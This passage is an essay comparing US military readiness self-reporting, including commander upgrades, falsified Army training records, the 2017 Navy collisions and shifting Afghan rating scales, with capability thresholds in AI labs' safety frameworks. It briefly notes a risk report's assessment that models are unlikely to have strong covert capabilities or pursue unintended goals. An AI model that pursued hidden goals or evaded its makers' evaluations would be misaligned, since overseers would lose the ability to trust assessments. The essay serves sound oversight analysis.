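# What military readiness reporting can teach about capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

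## What are readiness ratings and capability thresholds?

A readiness rating grades how able a military unit is to do its wartime or assigned job. In the United States, the unit's own commander gives the rating at least once a month, and it is sent up the chain of command to the Pentagon and, in summary, to Congress. A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. AI companies write such thresholds into public policies, test their models against them, and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one.

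Military units and AI labs both assess themselves, and the people who rely on the results often cannot check them. Armed forces have worked this way for decades, and auditors have found that units rate themselves too favourably and that the labels on the scale change meaning. Do AI labs have the same two problems, and would the remedies that armed forces have tried (objective metrics, outside inspection and standard definitions) work for them? Nobody seems to have published a full comparison, so the argument has to draw on separate records for each.

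### How a unit gets its grade

Federal law requires the Secretary of Defense to measure readiness in an "objective, accurate, and timely manner" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Pentagon does this through the Defense Readiness Reporting System (DRRS), which gathers commanders' reports. Congress often treats the reported readiness levels as a key input when working out how much money defence needs, according to Herrera's guide for members of Congress, *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* (2020).

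The main grade is the C-level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *Force Readiness Reporting* (2011) defines it for all the services. A C-1 unit has the resources and training for its full wartime mission. A C-2 unit can undertake most of that mission, and a C-3 unit can undertake many parts of it but not all. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training before it can undertake the mission, though its superiors may still send it to do part of the job. C-5 covers special cases, such as a unit halfway through changing its major equipment.

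The calculation starts with four measured areas. In each, the unit divides what it has by what it should have, rounds the result to a whole percentage, and looks up the corresponding level. For equipment condition and crews, it instead divides what works by what it has.

| Area | What the unit divides | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel (P) | People available by people required | 90% or more | 80–89% | 70–79% | under 70% |
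| Personnel (P) | Critical specialists available by critical posts | 85% or more | 75–84% | 65–74% | under 65% |
| Equipment on hand (S) | Items possessed by items required in wartime | 90% or more | 80–89% | 65–79% | under 65% |
| Equipment condition (R) | Working items by items on hand | 90% or more | 70–89% | 60–69% | under 60% |
| Training (T) | Ready crews by crews assigned, or tasks trained to standard by tasks required | 85% or more | 70–84% | 55–69% | under 55% |

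Aircraft have easier bands for condition: a squadron with 75 percent of its aircraft working reports R-1. Where an area has more than one measure, the lowest counts. The lowest of the four areas then sets the overall grade. (The Navy has a softer version of the rule, under which a ship can report one grade above its weakest mission area if only that one area is so weak.)

An invented tank battalion needs 600 soldiers and has 552 available (92 percent), which would be P-1. But it can fill only 98 of its 120 critical specialist posts (82 percent), so its personnel rating is P-2. It has 46 of its 50 required fighting vehicles (92 percent) and 182 of 200 items of support equipment (91 percent), so its rating for equipment on hand is S-1. Of the 46 vehicles, 39 work (85 percent), and a higher share of the support equipment works, so its rating for equipment condition is R-2. Of its 44 crews, 30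 are qualified and available (68 percent), so its training rating is T-3. Training is the lowest-rated area, so the battalion is C-3 overall.

One more qualified crew would bring the total to 31 of 44, which rounds to 70 percent. That would raise training to T-2 and the whole battalion from C-3 to C-2. None of the four levels shows that the battalion can field 39 working vehicles out of the 50 it is supposed to have, because equipment condition compares working vehicles with the vehicles on hand, not with the vehicles required.

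### What the commander may change

The commander may not alter the four area levels but may raise or lower the overall grade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct the commander to compare the computed grade with the written definition of each C-level, change it if the two do not match, and state the reason in the remarks. Legitimate reasons include high morale, older equipment that can stand in for what is missing, and good performance in recent operations. The commander of a unit short of critical people or equipment should also hesitate to report C-1, even if the calculation allows it. Reporting a better overall grade than the one computed from the measured data is called a commander's upgrade.

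How far a commander can move the grade depends on rank. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting* (2010), a battalion commander could move it by one level without approval, and by two with the approval of a colonel or an equivalent civilian higher up. A general commanding a division could move it by two levels without approval. Only Army headquarters could approve a three-level change, from C-4 to C-1 or the reverse. Under these rules, the invented battalion could report C-2 on its commander's word, and C-1 if a colonel agreed. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022) has since succeeded the 2010 edition.

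An upgrade can be legitimate, because the bands are crude and a commander may well know something they don't capture. The rules also leave the area levels unchanged, so anyone who opens the full report sees C-2 with T-3 beneath it and a written reason. Someone who sees only the overall grade sees neither the T-3 nor the reason.

The record is less complete than it looks, though, because judgement enters before the commander touches the overall grade. Herrera describes personnel levels as relatively objective and training as the area that allows the most subjectivity. In his method, the commander judges each essential task "trained", "needs practice" or "untrained", for three, two or one points. His example is a unit with two tasks trained, two needing practice and one untrained, which scores 11 points out of 15, or 73 percent. That would be T-2, except that any untrained task lowers the unit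 to T-3. If the commander had judged that last task to need practice instead, the score would be 12 out of 15, no untrained task would remain, and the unit would be T-2 on the joint bands without anyone having upgraded it. A ban on changing the area levels does not help much when one of the four already depends partly on the commander's opinion.

### Having the means and doing the job

The C-level shows whether a unit has what it should have, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that it does not by itself predict how well the unit will fight. Commanders therefore also rate whether the unit can do its job. *Military Readiness* (2021), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, calls the C-level "resource readiness" and the second rating "mission capability."

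To rate mission capability, the commander goes through a list of essential tasks, each with conditions and a standard, and answers "yes", "qualified yes" or "no" to whether the unit can do each one. These answers combine into an answer for the whole mission. The U.S. Army told commanders that the process has no algorithms or weighting factors, and that they must weigh resources and recent performance and apply their own judgement.

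The two ratings can disagree even when both are accurate. The invented battalion is C-3 because too few of its crews have qualified, but it may still be fully able to guard a supply route. Another battalion with every soldier and vehicle it needs may fail at a river crossing it has never rehearsed. Disagreement can also be a sign of a problem. The Army's 2010 regulation called it "inconsistent and illogical" for a unit to report C-4 for lack of resources or training and also "yes" for the mission it was designed to do. It still let commanders report both if they explained why the shortfalls did not matter.

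The two documents define the middle answer, "qualified yes", differently. In the Army regulation of April 2010, which cites a Pentagon definition, it means that the unit should be able to do the task to standard but nobody has yet seen it do so. In the joint instruction of May 2011, it means that the unit can do all or most of the task to standard under most conditions. Under the Army regulation, one "no" on the task list made the unit's overall answer "no", while the joint instruction lets the commander judge that the mission could still succeed despite a "no", and explain how.

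### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as severely dangerous and what it will do about them. The first appeared in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Nine contained capability thresholds. The most common dangers were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Nine frameworks set conditions under which the company would halt a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

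AI safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, but the law does not specify where those thresholds should be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further and calls for signatories to use "measurable" risk tiers, though each company still defines its own.

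The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a short example. It covers chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and then deploy them, where the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold is in version 3.4 of the policy, dated 8 July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

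That definition specifies a user, a task and a scale of harm, but it indicates how much help is too much only with the word "significantly". It has no equivalent of the 90 percent of required soldiers that makes a unit P-1. Other labs define the threshold differently. OpenAI's version, as METR quotes it, is based on "meaningful" assistance to novices compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. This sets a baseline, but "meaningful" is no more exact than "significantly". Google DeepMind's version is based on how much additional harm one would expect, at severe scale, from attackers with low to medium resources. A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds and not the others.

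Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. The policy requires each report to document the tests that the company and, where appropriate, outside parties have run on the models, along with the results and any other evidence the company considered. METR lists three kinds of biological test that Anthropic ran on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company ran uplift trials, which examine how much access to the model helps novices, tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

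The policy sets no pass mark for any of these tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead it relies on analysis and argument, and it acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A lab therefore decides which results matter partly after seeing them, whereas a battalion commander knows before the month starts exactly which calculations the report will contain. This may be unavoidable with such a new technology. In February 2026, however, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out a different threshold, for automated AI research, took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

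A model that crosses a threshold requires a safeguard level, a defined set of protections against the model's misuse, theft or misbehaviour. The chemical and biological threshold requires ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Its protections include classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. These must be at least as robust as the first set Anthropic deployed, though trusted users can get exemptions from them under access controls. The company also attacks its own defences, pays outsiders who find flaws in them, and guards the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run the model elsewhere.

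Next to this list, the policy has a more demanding column of recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously for the first threshold but gives no guarantee, since attackers adapt. It also states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The question "are the safeguards sufficient?" can therefore be read in two ways. Just as a battalion can have every vehicle on its list and still fail to cross a river, a lab can have every protection on its list and still lack a convincing argument that they work.

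### Who decides at Anthropic

The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. Afterwards, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects members of the board.

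The board and the trust must explicitly approve a decision to proceed only when it rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Outsiders must conduct a full review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Crossing the chemical and biological threshold does not by itself require a review, though the trust can request one.

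The same people have a large say over the policy's wording. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which the board approves in consultation with the trust, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. A battalion commander, by contrast, can overrule the calculated rating within limits but cannot change the table the Joint Chiefs wrote, including its 70 percent line for T-2.

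### Two ratings and two ways to go wrong

A lab rates both how dangerous its model is and how good its own safeguards are. (A military unit also submits two ratings, but both describe the unit.) The lab would like the danger to be low and the protection to be high. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes both kinds of lab rating in a single chapter on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. The chapter claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated.

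The two ratings partly back each other up, because a lab that underrates a model's capabilities may still have safeguards strong enough to contain it. But if the lab places the model below a threshold, the threshold does not require those safeguards, and nobody has to show that they would have worked. An error in the capability rating therefore does more harm than an equal error in the safeguards rating, at least where the lab has no other reason to protect the model.

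Optimistic self-rating means judging oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants. Suppose an AI lab sets its threshold at "significant help to novices" and tests its model by asking volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Volunteers with the model complete 14 of the 20 steps on average, and those without it complete 6. The lab keeps its threshold unchanged but concludes that the help is not significant, because a real attacker would face many further obstacles. That could be true, but the lab has not tested those obstacles, and its result suggests that the help is significant.

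Definitional drift is a change in what a grade or threshold requires while its label stays the same. Suppose the Joint Chiefs lowered the line for T-2 from 70 percent to 65. The invented battalion, with 30 of its 44 crews ready, would become T-2, and C-2 overall, without any extra training. The commander would have done nothing wrong. Drift can be well meant, and it can also make the standard stricter, as when experience shows that the old line was too easy. Either way, it makes ratings harder to compare over time. In this example, a reader who sees C-3 last year and C-2 this year will think that the battalion has improved.

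With a table of percentages, an auditor can tell drift from optimism by checking whether somebody changed the table or applied it generously. This is much harder with the chemical and biological threshold. If a lab reads "significantly" more loosely this year than last, the verdict can change while the policy text and test results stay the same, and an outsider could fairly call the result either drift or optimism.

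## Why do military units rate themselves too high?

A commander can have good reason to upgrade a unit's rating, so upgrades alone don't prove that US units rate themselves too favourably. Officers who admitted submitting untrue reports provide better evidence, as do investigators' findings about the Navy's ships in Japan after two fatal collisions in 2017. Auditors had criticised the reporting system for much longer, but they mostly showed how an optimistic rating could go unnoticed.

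### What GAO found

By 1998, auditors had been questioning the Pentagon's readiness reports for more than a decade. GAO concluded that year that the system for rating units, the predecessor of DRRS, suffered from imprecise measurements, late reports, subjective input and a lack of standardisation. "Subjective input" would cover the commander's upgrade as well as the opinions that go into the training level. GAO found that the next layer up, a monthly review of how ready the combined forces were for wartime scenarios, also depended heavily on commanders' judgement.

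GAO's complaint about subjectivity shows that commanders had room to be optimistic, but not whether they inflated their grades or by how much. To measure inflation, an auditor would have to count how many grades commanders raised and how many they lowered, then check how the upgraded units did in a later test. Without that test, even a large surplus of upgrades would prove little.

When Congress ordered a new reporting system in 1998, it was worried that official assessments contradicted what military personnel were seeing in the field. It wanted the system by April 2000, but when GAO checked in 2003, the Pentagon had only a directive and a concept, and expected full capability in 2007.

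By then the old system had a single database and automated data entry, but its ratings still came in broad bands, and the Pentagon did not have to give outsiders the exact percentages. A fully staffed unit could lose a tenth of its people and keep the same rating.

The ratings left out some problems, which made units look more ready than they were. GAO had reported that the ratings did not reflect restrictions on the use of training ranges, or whether a unit's chemical and biological defence equipment was usable.

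Congress had also required the Pentagon to report 19 further indicators, which closely matched a list that commanders had called important. The Pentagon reported 11 of them. The missing eight included morale, borrowed personnel and the condition of secondary equipment. The Pentagon said it had no source of data on morale and tracked borrowed personnel in only a limited part of the force. It argued that some of the other missing items were available elsewhere.

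The reports to Congress were also vague. One said that a shortage of people with critical skills was affecting Air Force training. It did not specify which skills were short, what training the service had missed, or whether any unit's rating had suffered. Pentagon officials agreed that they had summarised the information until no details were left, but said that adding details would take so much staff time that the report might be out of date by the time Congress received it. They rejected GAO's recommendation to improve the reports.

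GAO had found in 1998 that these quarterly reports accurately reflected the briefings given to the Pentagon's own leaders, and it did not accuse anyone of falsifying them. But they gave a highly aggregated view, in which problems at individual units did not stand out. A member of Congress reading one had little chance of noticing if a battalion's rating was too generous.

### "Lying to Ourselves"

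*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), by two retired officers at the Army War College, starts from the observation that the Army orders its units to do more training than they have time for. Units must therefore either report that they didn't do all of it or file false reports, and Wong and Gerras wanted to know which they did.

The arithmetic comes from a 2002 study by Wong, who added up all the training that higher headquarters required of company commanders and got 297 days. The commanders had 256 days available, so if every requirement took its full allotted time, a perfectly run company could complete about 86 percent of the total. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general examined companies preparing for deployment at 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory training and administrative tasks.

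Wong and Gerras then held discussions with what they call "scores" of officers, along with some civilians. They talked to captains at two bases, including a few Marines, to majors at a third, to staff officers in the Pentagon, and to former battalion and brigade commanders. Officers tended to begin by denying that they had ever submitted a false report. After about 20 minutes they started to hint that they had, usually in softer words such as "fudging" or "checking the box", and once somebody had admitted it, they told stories more freely.

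Many of the stories are about training. One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another walked in on a sergeant printing certificates with other people's names on them. A unit in a combat zone was required by its headquarters to hold a quarterly session on preventing sexual assault. It gathered its platoons around the radio and gave them one sentence of instruction.

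For months, a captain reported at logistics meetings that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were working, but believed they would all break down if ordered to move. In a formal readiness report, 90 percent would have been just enough for the top level for equipment condition.

Most of the officers did not think of themselves as liars. Wong and Gerras explain this with "ethical fading", a term from behavioural ethics for how people can stop noticing the moral side of a decision. An officer who signs for something untrue may feel uneasy the first time but hardly notices after hundreds of signatures. Officers also told themselves that the requirement was stupid, or that they were protecting their soldiers. One captain falsified a report on a possible brain injury by misstating how far a lieutenant had been from a bomb blast. The captain feared that losing the lieutenant during a handover between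 units would leave the soldiers without a leader and get some of them killed.

That last case is much more serious than skipping an online course. The officers were confident they could tell trivial requirements from serious ones, but they disagreed about which were which. Some thought it acceptable to keep quiet about a weapon fired by accident, while others considered this a serious breach of discipline. A headquarters that tolerates small untruths therefore cannot know which untruths each of its subordinates considers small.

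Wong and Gerras write that Army officers lie in the routine performance of their duties, but their interviews cannot show how common this is, because they drew no random sample and did not count answers. They also kept pressing after the first denials. Some of the discussions seem to have taken place in groups, where one good story may have prompted another. Most of the examples concern compliance paperwork rather than C-levels.

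On the other hand, the officers, who ranged from captains to colonels, were admitting to things that reflected badly on them. The inspector general's finding also doesn't depend on anyone being candid in an interview. As early as 1970, a War College study called inaccurate reporting "rampant" and found that officers of every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, perceived it. Together, these findings are strong evidence that untrue reports were common in the Army, but weaker evidence about how far they raised readiness ratings. Still, officers who invented training records were probably not always honest when they reported their unit's training level.

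### The destroyers in Japan

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship while crossing a crowded sea lane at night. On 21 August another destroyer, USS *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker near Singapore. The collisions killed 17 sailors. Both ships were based in Japan, and the inquiries produced an unusually detailed public record of how their fleet had judged itself ready.

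A Navy crew earns a separate certification for each kind of work, such as navigation, seamanship or air warfare, by passing exercises in front of assessors. Crews based in the United States normally completed theirs before deploying. The Navy treated the ships in Japan as permanently deployed, and their crews were supposed to renew their certifications between other tasks, on a rolling two-year cycle.

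GAO warned about this arrangement in May 2015. Planned schedules gave cruisers and destroyers based in the United States 26 percent of their time for training and gave those based in Japan none. Navy personnel called this "train on the margins". The Pentagon agreed that the ships needed a sustainable schedule and reported that year that it had drawn one up. In August 2017, the new schedule for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan was still under review.

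Meanwhile, *Navy Readiness*, Pendleton's (2017) Senate testimony for GAO, reports that the share of expired certifications among cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan rose from 7 percent in January 2015 to 37 percent in June 2017. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months. CNN (2017), citing a GAO analysis, reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

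The Navy's own figures support this. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) covered the two collisions, along with a third collision and a grounding earlier that year. It reports that the share of certifications completed by the Japan-based ships fell from 93 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016. The average time that cruisers and destroyers in the region spent at sea rose from 116 days in 2015 to 162 in 2016, and the Navy canceled 84 training events because of operational demands.

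When a ship's certification lapsed, Navy procedure was for the crew to write a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, or RAMP. The plan was supposed to explain why the crew could not recertify, what risks followed, how they would reduce those risks in the meantime (by borrowing experienced people, for example), and when they would complete the certification. The Navy meant these plans for rare cases, to let headquarters make an informed decision about whether to send the ship to sea.

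By 2017 nearly every U.S. Navy ship in Japan had at least one expired certification, each covered by a risk mitigation plan (RAMP). The plans almost always listed lack of training time as the cause and rescheduled training as the remedy. The Navy's review concluded that the plans had become an "administrative acknowledgement" that certifications had expired, and that they made ships appear always available. Commanders in the region relied on the plans when deciding which ships to use.

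Few people outside the region seem to have known how common this had become. According to Military Times' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* (2017), several retired senior Navy officials had never heard of the programme. Bryan Clark, a retired submariner and defence analyst, told Military Times that a temporary measure had in effect become the fleet's operating model.

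The record does not clearly show that expired certifications caused the collisions. *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (Maritime Executive, 2017), citing CNN's account of GAO documents, reported that the *Fitzgerald* lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the *McCain* six of ten. The Navy objected to the findings, and its own review found that all four ships in that year's accidents held valid certification in navigation, the skill that mattered most. Both accounts can be true if navigation was not among the ten. All four ships' surface warfare certifications had lapsed nine to 17 months earlier.

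The valid navigation certifications may be more worrying than the lapsed ones. Admiral William Moran, the Navy's second most senior officer, told Congress that a lapsed certification does not always mean an unqualified crew, Federal News Network reported. But a crew could hold a valid certification without being able to avoid a collision, because the exercises did not test whether it could keep track of other ships and stay clear of them. They also did not properly test whether the bridge could work with the combat information centre, the room where sailors follow nearby vessels on radar, so a crew could pass even if the two failed to work together.

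The *McCain* also shows that one person's rating can be too high. Three sailors on its bridge were on loan from USS *Antietam*, and the duty list showed all three as qualified. Two had qualification dates that matched the day they came aboard, and neither went through any requalification. The third, who had qualified within a few weeks of arriving, was at the console to which the crew accidentally transferred the steering. The helmsman reported that the steering had failed, but it was working the whole time. Years earlier, the Pentagon had told Congress that borrowed personnel was one of the indicators it could not yet report in a meaningful way.

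Crews can also overrate their ships in good faith, because they miss defects in their own equipment. When Navy inspectors examined surface ships, they found that the crews had recorded on average only 18 percent of the defects. According to the review, many sailors did not know their equipment or the maintenance procedures well enough to see what was wrong, and it did not accuse the crews of hiding defects.

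The Navy was investigating itself here, so its conclusions call for some caution. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* complained that a second inquiry, the Strategic Readiness Review, used vague language that excused senior leaders. That is a reason to doubt how the Navy assigned blame, but less reason to doubt its certification figures, which embarrassed the Navy and matched GAO's.

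### Where the bias comes from

Ambition is the most obvious cause. One officer told Wong and Gerras that a commander who truthfully reports that 85 percent of the unit has finished a course looks like a failure, because every other company commander in the Army has reported 100 percent. The Army was shrinking at the time, and officers did not want to stand out when it was deciding whom to keep. Each false report of 100 percent makes an honest 85 look worse, so the pressure to inflate grows. However, the evidence for this is what officers believed about their careers, as Wong and Gerras did not track who got promoted.

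A company commander with 297 days of requirements and 256 days to meet them will fall short, regardless of personal ambition or how the Army handles promotions. Protecting honest officers from punishment would make the 41-day shortfall easier to admit, but it would not remove it. Only senior leaders can do that, by deciding which requirements to drop, and Wong and Gerras accuse them of leaving that choice to the lowest levels.

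Something similar happened in Japan. Requests for ships came from several sources and headquarters did not rank them, so, in the words of the U.S. Navy review, "every task was a priority". Crews came to believe that their captains could not say no. Making the same command responsible for both preparing ships and using them made this worse. The review found that other fleets had structural checks to stop training from slipping unnoticed. In Japan, an officer who held a ship back for training left that same command without a ship it needed that week.

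Waivers work differently, because nobody has to lie. A RAMP openly stated that a certification had expired. If only one ship in a dozen had had a RAMP, it would have been a useful warning, but nearly every ship had one, so the plans no longer helped commanders tell risky ships from safe ones. Experience also seemed to justify the waivers, because ships with expired certifications came back safely and the number of Navy accidents had been slowly falling. Each safe return made the next waiver look more reasonable, although the ship may only have been lucky.

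The Strategic Readiness Review reached a similar conclusion about the wider Navy. Leaders had gradually accepted more risk and relaxed standards "to meet operational and fiscal demands", as the U.S. Navy (2018) told Congress. Optimism also began to change the definition of an available ship. The manual still required certification, but in practice a ship counted as available if it had either a certification or a plan to get one.

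Finally, people soften bad news as they pass it up the chain of command. In February 2017, four months before the collision, assessors tested the *Fitzgerald* in navigation. In their handwritten notes on most of the exercises, they recorded problems with communication between the bridge and other parts of the ship, but they did not mention the pattern in their summary comments. The U.S. Navy review found the same habit among visiting inspection teams in general. The teams gave their frankest criticism to the senior enlisted specialists on board, and many were reluctant to put sailors "on report" before the sailors had had a chance to improve. The captain got a thick file of details with no overall judgement, which made it hard to see what needed fixing.

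Deadlines can have a similar effect. A colonel told Wong and Gerras about a brigade report due on Friday. The battalions had to report on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday. Everyone involved knew that the companies were therefore describing events that had not happened yet.

Many of the people who received such reports knew they were unreliable. Staff officers in the Pentagon said that they did not trust the Army's compliance data, and some of them had sent in bad data themselves in earlier jobs. A reader who expects inflation can allow for it, but has to guess how much to take off, and will underrate a unit that really is at 100 percent. A member of Congress who sees only the summary may have no idea that the people who compiled it didn't believe the numbers, and so may not know to discount them.

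### In defence of the commander's judgement

The usual reason for letting commanders adjust the grade, despite the pressure on them to be optimistic, is that the numbers don't measure leadership or cohesion. Two battalions may have identical percentages for people, equipment and training, yet one has officers who have worked together for two years and the other has a staff that met last month. Their commanders know this, but the percentages don't show it. Commanders told GAO that morale mattered to readiness, and the Pentagon replied that it had no data on morale, so morale can affect the grade only through the commander's judgement.

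The collisions support this argument up to a point. The failures on the bridges were largely failures of teamwork. The first navigation check after maintenance used a yes-or-no checklist, and the later certification exercises also relied on checklists that did not assess the team as a whole. An experienced officer who watched the *Fitzgerald*'s crew for a few days might have learned more than the certification showed.

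But in that case good judgement would have meant a lower rating, and almost everything in the fleet encouraged a higher one. The qualities that commanders cite when they upgrade a unit can also mislead them. The joint rules allow a better grade for high morale, but the U.S. Navy review found that the surface fleet's "can-do" culture was one of the things that had undermined its safety standards. Surveys on 21 of the 22 ships based in Japan showed signs of exhaustion, stress or lack of sleep, but crews tended to believe that motivation and caffeine would make up for the missing rest. A captain who sees a tired but willing crew can easily overrate it while sincerely believing the rating is right.

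Units sometimes rate themselves too low. One officer told Wong and Gerras that units arriving in a combat zone would lay out their equipment and declare shortages of everything. The Army then sent replacements for things the units had never lost. This is a single anecdote, but it makes sense that units would exaggerate shortages when reporting them brings new equipment and hide them when it angers a superior.

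Whole services have a similar incentive, since Congress considers readiness when it decides how much money they need. That incentive might explain part of the persistently low readiness that the Navy and the other services were reporting in 2016, but some of the problem was clearly real. Pendleton told the Senate that maintenance had overrun on 107 of 169 surface ships between 2011 and 2016, and that reports of broken or degraded equipment had nearly doubled between 2009 and 2014. The Navy was telling Congress that its readiness was low while its commanders in Japan kept treating ships with expired certifications as available for the next task.

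## How did the rating scale for Afghan forces change?

The NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan rewrote its rating scale, whereas the US Navy in Japan relaxed its standard without changing the manual. Between 2005 and 2015, the coalition used four systems for rating the Afghan army and police, and under one of them it changed the grades four times in 16 months. This is probably the best documented case of military rating definitions shifting over time, because the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US government watchdog, later compared the versions.

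Much depended on the ratings. The coalition planned to hand responsibility for security to the Afghans by the end of 2014. Congress, which by then had appropriated almost $53 billion to train, equip and sustain their forces, wanted to know how many units could operate on their own. Afghan units supplied much of the raw data, but coalition troops who worked with them assigned the ratings. Those troops had come to build up the units, so they were partly judging their own work.

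### The grade that cost a unit its mentors

The first system, Capability Milestones, ran from July 2005 to April 2010 and graded units from CM1, the best, to CM4. Official statements described a CM1 unit as capable of "independent operations", but SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) identified three definitions of CM1 in use within a six-week period. A November 2009 coalition order allowed a CM1 battalion to need outside help with air support, medical evacuation and artillery. A rating form with the same date required more than 85 percent of full capability. In January 2010, the regional command in western Afghanistan described a CM1 battalion as capable of independent operations and listed no exceptions.

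The system also made units look stronger than they were. For army units, the personnel measure compared the number of soldiers assigned with the number authorised, whether or not those assigned were present. One battalion had 795 of its 796 authorised soldiers assigned, so it was rated CM1 for personnel. SIGAR calculated that the rating would have been CM3 if it had counted only the 469 soldiers present for duty. In a top-rated police district in the east, the auditors found ten vehicles but only three capable drivers.

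Afghan units nevertheless had a reason to avoid the top grade, CM1. When an army unit reached it, the coalition moved some of the unit's mentors to weaker units. The coalition planned to withdraw mentors altogether from police districts that held CM1 through a monitoring period. Mentors brought protection, expertise, supplies, money and prestige. One mentor in the north said the police there relied on the coalition for all repairs. A coalition team that checked CM1 army units reported that the units feared the grade would mean "you're on your own".

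Mentors and coalition officials told SIGAR that this discouraged units from improving. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) pointed out that it also gave units a reason to report themselves less capable than they were. American commanders, who don't lose fuel and repairs when they report a better grade, are mostly tempted to overstate how capable their units are.

The fear was reasonable, judging by the one police district that had completed the process by March 2010. Baghlan-e Jadid, in the north, first reached CM1 in August 2008, and the coalition withdrew its mentors in June 2009. Nobody assessed the district after that, yet the coalition's report for March 2010 still listed it as CM1. When SIGAR asked to visit in February 2010, US police mentors said they could not support the trip because the district was not secure. One coalition official believed the district's police force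 had "withered away to the point that it barely functions".

Between February 2009 and January 2010, 22 of the 31 police districts and 20 of the 51 army battalions that had held the top grade, CM1, also lost it. Among the police, trained officers quit or were posted elsewhere, and the coalition did not have enough mentors to keep up the training. A CM2 unit might therefore have been hiding its ability so that it could keep its mentors, while a CM1 unit might already have lost the ability that earned it the grade. Someone reading the totals in Washington could not tell how much these errors offset each other.

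### New names for the grades

In April 2010 the coalition's joint command, which ran day-to-day operations, replaced the milestones with the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool (CUAT). Afghan units supplied figures on people, equipment and training. Coalition advisers used those figures and their own judgement to give each unit an overall grade, along with grades in 14 areas such as leadership and logistics. SIGAR's *Reconstructing the ANDSF* (2017) lists the titles in each version. (For the third grade in August 2011, the table below follows the 2014 audit, which has "partners" where the later list has "assistance".)

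| Grade | April 2010 | July 2010 | October 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Effective with advisors | Independent | Independent | Independent with advisors |
| Second | Effective with assistance | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors |
| Third | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Effective with assistance | Effective with assistance | Effective with partners |
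| Fourth | Barely effective | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Developing | Developing with partners |
| Lowest | Ineffective | Ineffective | Established | Established |

For the fourth change, in September 2010, the command kept the July titles and altered only their colours. Every version also had a "not assessed" category.

In July 2010 the command added "independent" at the top, which pushed several of the old titles down a place. "Effective with advisors" was the best grade in June and the second best in July, so anyone who tracked the number of units with that title across the summer was comparing two different grades. In October the command renamed the lowest grade from "ineffective" to "established". A reader without the key would hardly guess that "established" meant the lowest grade.

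The most disputed change came in August 2011, when the rating "independent" became "independent with advisors". *Afghanistan Security* (Johnson and Pickup, 2012), testimony for GAO, defines both ratings. An "independent" unit could plan, carry out and sustain the full range of its missions without help from coalition forces. A unit rated "independent with advisors" could plan, carry out and sustain its mission, but could call for coalition forces when necessary.

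Explaining the changes, command officials told SIGAR that ratings had become "artificially inflated" over time and that the people giving them had a limited understanding of how the grades differed. The officials also wanted to see more clearly when a unit no longer needed help, so that they could send its advisers to weaker or newer units. If so, the changes were partly an attempt to correct optimistic ratings. Adding a harder top grade, as the command did in July 2010, is a plausible way to do that. It is harder to see how the August 2011 version would have helped, because it let a unit keep calling on the coalition and still get the top grade.

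### Did the standard fall?

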